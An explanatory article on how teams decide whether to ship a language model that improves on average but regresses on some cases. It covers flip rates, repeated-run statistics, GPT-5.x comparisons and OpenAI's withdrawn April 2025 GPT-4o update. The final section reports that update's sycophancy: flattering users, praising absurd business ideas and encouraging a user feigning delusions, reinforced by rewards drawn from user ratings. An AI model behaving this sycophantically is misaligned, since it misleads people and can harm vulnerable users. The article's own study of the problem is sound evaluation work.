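# When a new language model is better overall but worse on some cases: how teams decide whether to ship

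## What a mixed evaluation result is

Before a company replaces a language model, a team usually runs the old and new models on the same set of cases. A case is one input, such as a question or a coding task, together with the rule for grading the answer. The team averages the results into an aggregate score and can also compare the models case by case. Usually the new model has the higher aggregate score but still gets some cases wrong that the old model got right. Anything the new model does worse is a regression, and a higher aggregate score with regressions is a mixed evaluation result.

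For example, *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on 26 physics questions about reading graphs of motion. The average share of correct answers rose from 43% to 84%, and GPT-5 got 15 of the questions right on every attempt. Accuracy rose from 1.6% to 100% on one question but fell from 81.6% to 40% on another, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answer choices. Few people would keep GPT-4 because of that one question, but the decision is harder when the overall gain is only a few points or when someone depends on the case that got worse.

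### Testing before release

OpenAI described its routine for testing new ChatGPT models in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It begins with offline evaluations, which test the model on stored cases with no live users. They cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model will be. Staff who know the intended behaviour well also talk to the candidate to look for faults that automated tests miss. OpenAI informally calls these conversations "vibe checks".

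Some safety tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the release until someone resolves it. As of May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (confident invention) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. For its most advanced models, it also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people attack them to find weaknesses. The last step was a small A/B test, in which some users got the new version and others the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use.

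These stages produce different kinds of evidence, which can conflict. Offline evaluation is best suited to finding individual regressions, because the team runs both models on the same cases. In an A/B test, the two groups of users mostly ask different things, so the team can compare little besides averages. An expert tester may have only an impression and no score.

### Why answers change that nobody meant to change

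In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix one function without changing the rest, but a language model uses one large set of numbers to produce every answer, and further training changes those numbers for every use of the model. OpenAI starts an update from a base model, trains it on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. An adjustment that looked harmless when tested alone can have different effects when combined with others.

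A harmless case shows one way this happens. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit OpenAI's models had picked up of mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality at the time, and one reward signal encouraged that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As creature words became more common in samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that what a model learns will stay "neatly scoped". The company also found creature words in the example answers it used for later training, so the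 habit could reinforce itself.

Results on individual cases can change even without a misplaced reward. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Both scored 78.3%, yet they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would turn 5.2% of the images from right to wrong and another 5.2% from wrong to right, leaving the average unchanged. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) found similar changes in language software in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*. When they retrained two programs that work out the grammar of sentences, changing only the random seed, between 3.4% and 3.7% of all sentences went from fully right to wrong.

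### Counting what broke and what got fixed

A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. The reverse is a positive flip. Every other case stays as it was, right both times or wrong both times. The new model's correct answers therefore consist of the cases both models got right plus the positive flips, and the old model's consist of the cases both got right plus the negative flips. Subtract one from the other and the shared part cancels:

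change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

with both rates taken as shares of all cases. A gain of one point could be 1% fixed and nothing broken, or, in an example from Cai and colleagues, 6% fixed and 5% broken.

Take a test of 1,000 cases. The old model gets 800 right and the new one 840. Here are two ways to arrive there:

| | Update with breaks | Update without breaks |
|---|---|---|
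| Both models right | 750 | 800 |
| Positive flips (fixed) | 90 | 40 |
| Negative flips (broken) | 50 | 0 |
| Both models wrong | 110 | 160 |
| New model right, in total | 840 | 840 |

The aggregate score is 84% in both columns. A customer who already uses the old model would have reason to prefer the second column, but a new customer would have no basis for choosing between them from the totals alone.

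Researchers report the negative flips in the first column in different ways, so their figures are not always comparable. Yan and colleagues divide them by all cases, which gives a negative flip rate of 5% here (50 of 1,000). Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 6.25% (50 of 800). The first figure is the share of the whole test that broke. The second is the chance that a case that used to work now fails, which is closer to what an existing user wants to know. Cai and colleagues add negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make. Here that is about 31% (50 of 160), and in their experiments it reached 29%.

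The two versions of the negative flip rate differ more when the old model got fewer cases right. Sheng and Lu compared successive versions of several small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Between versions 0.2 and 0.3 of a model from the company Mistral, accuracy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems rose by 1.8 points. The older version got 449 of the problems right, and the newer one failed 248 of those. The negative flip rate is therefore 55.2% when measured against the problems the older version got right, and about 5% when measured against the full set.

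Most of their updates were less dramatic. From Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, accuracy on the same mathematics set rose by 7.5 points, but Qwen3 missed 180 of the 3,437 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly (5.2%). On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen3 missed 365 of 1,245 such questions (29.3%). Sheng and Lu used 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, so the identity above implies roughly 428 fixes and a net gain of about 63 questions from nearly 800 changes.

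Part of that churn is probably guesswork. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will produce negative flips on 25% of them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the options. If the 1,000 cases in the table were four-option questions, this assumption would imply that the old model got about 67 of its 800 correct answers by luck, and that in about 11 of the 50 breaks the old model guessed right and the new one guessed wrong. The assumption is crude, since models often rule out one or two options, but the correction removes some false alarms without rerunning the evaluation.

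### How many breaks to expect

One way to judge whether 50 broken cases is a lot is to compare it with the number expected if the two models' errors were independent. The old model is right on 80% of cases and the new one is wrong on 16%, so independent errors would produce negative flips on 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8% of cases, or 128 in the example. They would also produce 168 positive flips, so the net gain would still be 40. Yan and colleagues divide the observed rate of negative flips by this baseline so that they can compare updates between models of different accuracy. In the example, the 50 negative flips are 39% of the baseline.

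Real updates fall below the baseline because models tend to fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models.

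More recent figures suggest roughly what an ordinary update should look like. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured how strongly the errors of 15 current models correlate, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Across a mix of fairly easy tests, the average was 0.53 for two models from the same developer and 0.46 for two from different developers. The update with 50 breaks also comes to 0.53. The update with no breaks would need 0.87, the highest value possible given the two models' accuracies. On a harder test, Chen found only 0.40 for models from the same developer, which would mean about 69 breaks in the example.

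These numbers come from Chen's comparison of large and small models that a developer sells side by side, and two successive versions of one model might resemble each other more or less than those do. Still, they suggest that 50 negative flips is close to what retraining normally produces, and that a team that demands none is asking for an unusual result. The count alone doesn't show whether those 50 flips matter.

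### For shipping and for holding back

The argument for shipping is that the new model fixes 90 cases and breaks only 50. If each case stands for something a user wants done, the new model does 840 of them and the old one 800, so keeping the old one leaves 90 failures in place to protect 50 successes. The users who would have benefited don't complain, because they never learn what they missed. A candidate that breaks nothing is also unlikely. Yan and colleagues, who want fewer regressions, point out that a developer can always get the negative flip rate to zero by copying the old model, but then nothing improves. They also observe that companies update their classifiers only occasionally, despite a steady supply of better ones, because any regression might disrupt the systems around them. In the meantime, users still face failures that a newer model would fix.

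People who would hold the new model back doubt that fixing one case makes up for breaking another. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowing one US president does not compensate for forgetting another. The loss also falls on users, who had built habits and software on the 50 cases that worked and had probably found ways around the 90 that did not. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues argue that people form a picture of what a model can do and have to revise it after every update, which is most annoying when a familiar use gets worse. Cai and colleagues imagine a voice assistant that stops understanding someone's favourite way of asking about traffic. An average also gives every case the same weight, so breaking a question about a drug dose is offset by fixing one about film trivia. These arguments rest more on plausible examples than on measured harm, but the one about averages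 does not depend on how users feel.

Whether a team should rely on the overall score depends on whether it is reasonable to add the cases together. If the cases are a fair sample of many similar requests, it is, and the total deserves a good deal of weight. If the team has specific obligations in particular cases, it is not, and the team might decide in advance how much worse the new model can do on each of them.

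The answer also depends on who is asking. A developer deciding whether to release a model can retrain it, delay it or keep the old version available. A business that builds a product on that model has fewer choices. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that the vendor controls the updates and retires old models on a published schedule, so customers must move to a successor or lose access. A business that rejects the new model is therefore often only delaying the switch, or has to change vendors. The cases it cares about may also be very different from the developer's. If 20 of the 50 broken cases concern insurance claims, an insurer could reasonably judge the new model worse even though the developer judges it better. Both should be slow to trust the figure of 50 if it comes from a single attempt at each case, because a model can answer the same question correctly once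 and wrongly the next time.

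## From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol: how many regressions are real

A model's pass probability on a case is the chance that it answers the case correctly on one attempt. If the pass probability is 70%, two runs of the same model will give different results 42% of the time, and half of those differences will look like regressions. A team has to run each model on the same case many times to tell these chance differences from real regressions.

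Xu and Wu did this with the OpenAI models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol, its flagship, on July 9, 2026. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), showed Sol ahead of GPT-5.5 on almost every test listed. Sol scored 94.6% against GPT-5.5's 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 89% against 85.3% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Xu and Wu wanted to know what such averages leave out, so they compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Sol, and GPT-5.4 with Sol.

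### Fifty attempts at each question

Xu and Wu used 900 public test questions: 500 from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 from IFBench (following precise instructions). They asked each of the three models every question 50 times between July 30 and August 13, 2026, for 135,000 answers in total. The requests differed only in the model's name, as they would if a business switched models without rewriting its software. All three models ran at medium reasoning effort, which is Sol's default according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol*. The results may not hold for Sol in ChatGPT, because OpenAI introduced a separate version there on August 6, according to its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

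For each question, Xu and Wu compared how many of 50 answers each model got right. Suppose the old model gets 45 right and the new one 30. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both models had the same chance of answering correctly. Here it is about 0.1%, so luck is a poor explanation. If the new model had got 35 right, the probability would be about 2%.

A result of 2% sounds convincing for one question, but a team that tested 500 SuperGPQA questions and accepted everything below 5% could expect up to 25 false alarms even if nothing had changed. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%. It ranks the probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/500, the second with 5% × 2/500, and so on. The largest probability below its limit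 sets the cutoff. For GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on SuperGPQA, 68 questions passed, which puts the cutoff near 0.7%, so a fall from 45 to 35 would not have counted.

To count as reliable, a change also had to be at least 20 percentage points. This requirement mattered little, because even 50 attempts can seldom establish a smaller change. When a model is right about half the time, its pass probability has to move by nearly 30 points before Fisher's test gives a result below the cutoff. With a threshold of 10 points, the share of SuperGPQA questions that regressed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have been 5.2% instead of 5.0%.

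So a question can get noticeably worse without being counted as a regression. Xu and Wu called a question practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for its change lay entirely within 20 percentage points of zero, and inconclusive if the question fitted none of the other groups. A question that went from 50 right answers out of 50 to 46 would probably count as practically equivalent, even though the new model got it wrong 8% of the time and the old one never did. That error rate may be unacceptable for a question about drug doses, even if it would be fine for trivia.

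As a final check, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each question, split them at random into two groups of 50, and reran the whole procedure. They did this 1,000 times, found no reliable changes, and concluded that every change they report is above the noise. That conclusion is slightly too strong. No question has really changed in the shuffled data, so the first question on the ranked list must meet a limit of 0.01%, and almost nothing passes. In the real data, the many true changes raise the cutoff, which lets a few false ones pass too. At a 5% false-discovery rate, perhaps 20 of the study's 457 reliable changes are due to chance.

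### Gains and losses in every comparison

Each upgrade produced both reliable improvements and reliable regressions on all three tests. The shares in this table are of all questions in the test:

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
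| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

All three averages rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but 56 of the 900 questions reliably regressed (5.0%, 6.0% and 8.3% of the questions behind the three averages). Another 92 improved. A team that looked only at averages would have approved the switch without knowing about the 56 regressions.

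The case for Sol depends on which model a business already uses. On Omni-MATH, switching from GPT-5.4 to Sol raises the score by 3.2 points and 5 of the 100 questions regress, while switching from GPT-5.5 lowers it by 4.1 points and 15 regress. GPT-5.5 had made large gains on these questions, and Sol lost some of those gains, which a business that skipped GPT-5.5 would never notice. Regressions measured against the previous release are therefore a poor guide for businesses that are two releases behind.

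### What a single run would have found

Most teams don't run each case 50 times. To see what they miss, Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model and compared those. Across all nine rows of the table, the single answers went from right to wrong 175 times. The 50-attempt results sort these apparent regressions as follows:

| What 50 attempts showed | Right-to-wrong flips in the single draws |
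|---|---|
| Reliable regression | 87 |
| Inconclusive | 54 |
| Practically equivalent | 26 |
| Reliable improvement | 8 |

Half of the apparent regressions were reliable ones. Eight were actually improvements, which can look like regressions by chance when each model answers a question only once. If the probability of passing a question rises from 40% with the old model to 70% with the new one, the old model will still be right and the new one wrong in 12% of single comparisons (0.40 × 0.30).

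Comparing a single answer from each model also missed more than half of the reliable regressions. Of the 202, only 87 appeared as right-to-wrong flips. In 105 cases the two answers were both right or both wrong, and in 10 the answer went from wrong to right. We should expect this too, because when a question's pass probability falls from 90% to 60%, a single comparison will show a right answer followed by a wrong one only 36% of the time.

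To save money, a team might run every case once and repeat only the ones that flipped. That would remove most of the false alarms, but the 115 regressions that the first run missed would stay undetected. The team would also find it hard to guess which cases these are, since Sheng and Lu found no single signal that predicts flips across models and tasks.

A few repeats are not enough to judge individual cases. With three attempts per model, even a drop from three right answers to none has a p-value of 0.10 under Fisher's test. With ten attempts, a question has to fall from ten right answers to four for the p-value to drop to about 0.01. A team that can run only a few attempts can still learn something about average performance, but it should not assume that every case on its list of regressions is real.

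### How certain the average is

The average is easier to measure because good and bad luck on different questions partly cancel out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate what uncertainty remains. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and recommends comparing two models question by question. For each question, a team subtracts the old score from the new one, which gives +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 for no change. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by the square root of the number of questions. If *f* is the share fixed, *b* the share broken and *n* the number of questions, that comes to

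standard error = √[(*f* + *b* − (*f* − *b*)²) / *n*]

In Xu and Wu's single draws on 500 SuperGPQA questions, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 27 that GPT-5.4 had missed and missed 20 that GPT-5.4 had answered correctly, a net gain of 7 questions, or 1.4 points. The standard error is √[(0.054 + 0.040 − 0.014²) / 500], which is also about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) therefore runs from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 4.1, so a team could not conclude from this run alone that GPT-5.5 was better. To detect a gain of this size four times out of five, the team would need roughly 3,800 questions.

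If the team had treated the two scores as separate measurements, the standard error would have been about 3 points. Pairing helps because mostly the same questions are hard for both models. If a sample contains many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes little. Pairing needs no extra model runs, only the question-by-question results.

Customers often have only the published averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for this case, based on a very large number of model pairs. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to that of a single model's score, √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*], where *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the rule gives about 1.7 points for the two scores in OpenAI's announcement.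 Sol led by one point, or two questions, which is too small a lead to mean much by itself, although averaging several answers per question would make the estimate more precise. On SuperGPQA the rule gives about 2.2 points where the flips gave 1.4, so it can overstate the uncertainty when two models are very alike.

Wang separates two sources of chance. One is the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have suited the new model better or worse. The other is variation in the model's answers to the same question. Repeated attempts reduce only this variation, but Wang finds that it is the larger source for most pairs of models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can establish that one model is better only if the scores differ by about 11 points. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated answers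 lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

The benefit of repeating each question shrinks fairly quickly. In an example of Miller's, where difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third, four reduce it by half, and more can never reduce it by over two-thirds. A team that cares about the average should therefore run each question a few times and spend the rest of its budget on more questions. A team deciding about particular cases needs to spend its budget on repeating them, because adding other questions doesn't help.

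A comparison of single draws can mislead even when its standard error is correct. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by only 1.9 points over 50 attempts, but the single draws showed 42 fixes and 19 breaks, a gain of 7.7 points, or about three times its standard error of 2.6. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the loss was 3.9 points over 50 attempts and 7.3 in the single draws. Both single-draw comparisons used the same GPT-5.5 answers. If that draw was lucky, it exaggerated both the gain over GPT-5.4 and Sol's loss. Teams that store one run of the current model and compare every candidate with it are exposed to the same error.

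### How the mix of questions changes the average

A precise average can still be the wrong one for a particular user. SuperGPQA labels each question easy, middle or hard. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the score rose by 3.1 points on the easy questions and 1.8 on the middle ones, and fell by 1.0 on the hard ones. The overall change is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by its share of the questions:

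| Difficulty | Change (points) | Share in Xu and Wu's sample | Share in a harder mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +3.1 | 31% | 10% |
| Middle | +1.8 | 41% | 10% |
| Hard | −1.0 | 28% | 80% |
| **Overall change** | | **+1.4** | **−0.3** |

If 80% of a company's questions are hard, the 1.4-point gain becomes a loss of about 0.3 points. The models and their answers are the same in both columns. The overall change becomes negative once hard questions make up roughly 70% of the mix.

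This example shows how the arithmetic works, but it is weak evidence that Sol is worse at hard questions. A one-point fall on 140 questions is fewer than two questions, and Xu and Wu do not report how uncertain it is. It is safer to conclude that Sol improved on SuperGPQA's easy and middle questions and hardly changed on the hard ones. This result therefore gives a company with mostly hard questions little reason either to upgrade or to refuse.

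The same caution applies to scores on individual subjects. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the overall SuperGPQA score rose by 2.3 points, while the score on its 57 medical questions fell by 3.2. The medical score then rose by 6.2 points with Sol. A hospital would want to check a result like that with more questions of its own. The military science score fell by 27.5 points in the first upgrade, but the sample has only four questions on the subject, and one or two bad ones could account for the whole drop. A few questions can also affect the total score. Five questions at the highest difficulty level account for about a quarter of the 4.1 points that Sol lost on Omni-MATH.

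Average costs can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI bills developers by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. On IFBench, the median request used 992 tokens with GPT-5.5 and 1,118 with Sol, an increase of 13%. The threshold for the most expensive 5% of requests rose by 68%, from 3,339 tokens to 5,613. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the team had looked at average and median usage before launching Sol and had missed cases where usage at the high end was much higher.

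### Right content, wrong format

Sol's clearest loss was on IFBench, where its average score was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's and it did reliably worse on 40 of the 300 questions. Whether this matters to a business depends on how it uses the answers.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests whether models follow exact constraints. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with one or two of 58 types of constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. A short program checks only whether the answer meets the constraints, so an answer can pass while doing the rest of the task badly.

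The program scores each answer in two ways, strict and loose. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this distinction for an earlier test. In the paper's example, a model must end an email with the words "P.S. I do like the cake". The model does so but puts the sentence in bold, which adds asterisks to the text. A strict check fails the answer because the email doesn't end with exactly those words.

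Loose scoring allows for this. The program checks the original text and every version made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:"), the last line (often "Hope it helps"), or any combination of these. The answer passes if any version satisfies the constraint. Zhou and colleagues warn that this can also pass wrong answers. For example, an answer over its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. They recommend loose scoring as a supplement to strict scoring, not a replacement.

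Sol scores 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on IFBench under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it under loose scoring. Each model gave 15,000 answers. The number that failed both checks rose from 4,528 with GPT-5.5 to 4,534 with Sol, while the number that failed only the strict check rose from 771 to 1,352. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from answers that satisfied the constraint once the program had cleaned them up.

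Sol is 2.0 points worse than GPT-5.4 under strict scoring but about 0.7 points better under loose scoring, so whether the direct upgrade looks like a regression depends on the scoring method.

An extra opening line is at most a small annoyance to a person reading the answers, so in that case the loose score is closer to what matters. But the extra line may break a program that reads them, and Xu and Wu rightly count that as a functional regression. It may be easy to fix, because software that strips the extra text could recover many of the lost answers. Xu and Wu applied the loose check only to the averages, so we don't know how many of the 40 regressed questions would still count as regressions under it.

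### A similar study of Llama and Qwen

An earlier study, *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), compared much smaller models: Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, in versions with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions on physics, law, psychology and economics, ten times each. Llama's average rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of the questions improving reliably and 10.3% getting worse. Qwen's rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% improving and 12.7% getting worse. The Llama counts are not fully consistent, since another breakdown in the paper would put the shares at about 16% and 13.5%.

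Cacioli's test is the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which therapists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. He divided each question's change by a standard error and called the change reliable if the result exceeded 1.96. But he used one standard error for all questions in each pair of models. The models got most MMLU-Pro questions either right every time or wrong every time, and this low variation reduced the standard error so much that a change of two answers in ten counted as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from that same model will differ by at least that much about half the time.

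Cacioli acknowledges that using a single standard error is a simplification. When he used separate standard errors for different difficulty levels, he found even more changes that counted as reliable, and he took this as a sign that his main analysis was cautious. That conclusion is hard to accept for questions in the middle of the difficulty range. But many of the changes he found are too large to be luck. About 71% of the Llama questions he flagged moved by at least four answers in ten, which would happen by chance only about 12% of the time on a question with a pass probability of 50%. Among the flagged Qwen questions, the median change was nine answers in ten.

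He also found that among the questions Llama 3 got right at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved, while among those it got right at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none got worse. Looking only at what used to work can therefore mislead. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, a statistical effect that can appear even when a model hasn't got worse. A question with a score of ten out of ten can only stay the same or fall, and some of those perfect scores were lucky. A model with an 80% chance of passing a question gets ten out of ten about one time in nine, and will most likely score lower the next time without having changed.

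If a team tests a new model only on cases the old model got right, it will see losses even if the two models are equally good. It can avoid this by running the old model again on those cases and using only the second run as the baseline. But regression to the mean doesn't explain everything Cacioli found. Llama 3.1 got worse mainly in physics and Qwen3 mainly in law, and a purely statistical effect should not be concentrated in different subjects for different model families.

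Cacioli shuffled the version labels as a check, as Xu and Wu did later. For Qwen, 254 questions got worse, which did not exceed the chance level of 299. But the check probably can't show that these regressions were all noise. Cacioli describes the shuffling as "block-level". If a block is the full set of ten answers to a question, each shuffle either swaps the old and new results for that question or leaves them alone. A large change then remains large, and only its direction is random. The reported chance level fits this reading. Qwen's results changed on 560 questions, and if a coin toss decided whether each change was a gain or a loss, there would be about 299 losses or fewer in 95% of tries.

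On that reading, the result means only that losses were not unusually common compared with gains, as expected for an update that raised the average. Xu and Wu instead mixed the individual answers to each question, which tests whether a change of that size could be luck. Their check is therefore more useful to a team that wants to know whether its regressions are real.

Cacioli also compared his results with a single run of each Llama model, with the model always choosing its most likely next word. The single run missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it showed were not reliable. Xu and Wu's random draws missed slightly more than half. The two studies used different models, questions and definitions of a reliable change, but both suggest that a single run is a poor way to find out which cases broke.

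### How far the figures apply

Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had room to change. They first tried 30 questions from each of 11 candidate tests, and ruled out a test if fewer than 35% of those questions had at least one model answering correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. MMLU-Pro failed, with 2 questions out of 30. This choice makes sense for a study of change, because a question that every model always gets right shows no difference between them. But it also means that the shares of regressed questions, from 4.4% to 15%, are not rates for ordinary traffic.

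Cacioli's results show how much such a choice can matter. Across all 2,000 questions, 28% changed reliably between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. When he left out the questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, the figure was 86%. If most of a company's requests are routine ones that any recent model can handle, it should expect a much smaller share of regressions than Xu and Wu found. A company with long or unusual tasks might see more. For example, Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* reports that on 711 business workflows, every GPT-5.6 configuration it matched with GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 did. Xu and Wu also studied only models from OpenAI, which released a newer one, GPT-6.1 Sol, on September 29 (OpenAI, 2026).

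The shuffling could not detect one other possible source of error. Xu and Wu finished all the GPT-5.4 requests before starting on GPT-5.5, and finished those before starting on Sol, so a change in OpenAI's service from one week to the next would look like a difference between models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which measured how much more money models would invest in people with an elite education, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Within a single run, Sol's preference for these people rose from 0.27 to 0.42 standard deviations between the first half and the second, about as much as it changed over five weeks. The shift is not statistically clear after allowing for the number of comparisons in that audit, so it does not prove that Sol drifts.

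A team can guard against this by alternating requests to the two models instead of testing them one after the other. It can also test one model twice, some days apart, and compare the two batches as if they came from different models. Any reliable regressions between the batches cannot come from a model change, so the team knows how many to discount when it tests the real upgrade. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of comparison between two samples of the same model.

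## GPT-4o in 2025: an update withdrawn and a removal reversed

Repeating a test 50 times helps only if the test measures the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good results in offline evaluations and an A/B test. Three days after the update reached all users, the company began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was much less sycophantic and made fewer factual errors. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying users.

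### How the April update reached users

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

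Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If only the main signal counts, training favours the candid answer. If the main signal is weighted at 60% and user ratings at 40%, the candid answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours the flattering answer.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the decision to launch, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone,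 thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and praised users too heavily.

The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company could not measure this unease. The numbers it did have were good, and it decided to launch.

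The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. HH wrote that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT had advised another user to put $30,000 into selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT also encouraged a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

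OpenAI restored a version from late March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had blamed "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's measurable gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are not enough to establish how many crises a less sycophantic model would have prevented, or which version mattered most, but they are a reason to doubt that better coding scores could make up for GG's behaviour.

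### Why the A/B test favoured the flaw

Flattery can raise every measure that OpenAI used in its A/B tests: ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. If the old model gets a thumbs-down for pointing out the problems and the new model gets a thumbs-up for calling the plan brilliant, the A/B test records an improvement.

Averages hid the regressions that Xu and Wu found between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but each question had a correct answer, so comparing the models question by question could reveal them. With HH, looking at individual conversations would not have helped as long as user approval was the measure, because approval could rise in the conversations where the model behaved worst. Testing more users would only have given a more precise estimate of how much people liked the model.

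The A/B test was also a poor check on the new reward signal, because both relied on user feedback. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then measured whether users approved of the result, so a good score partly showed that the training had worked as designed.

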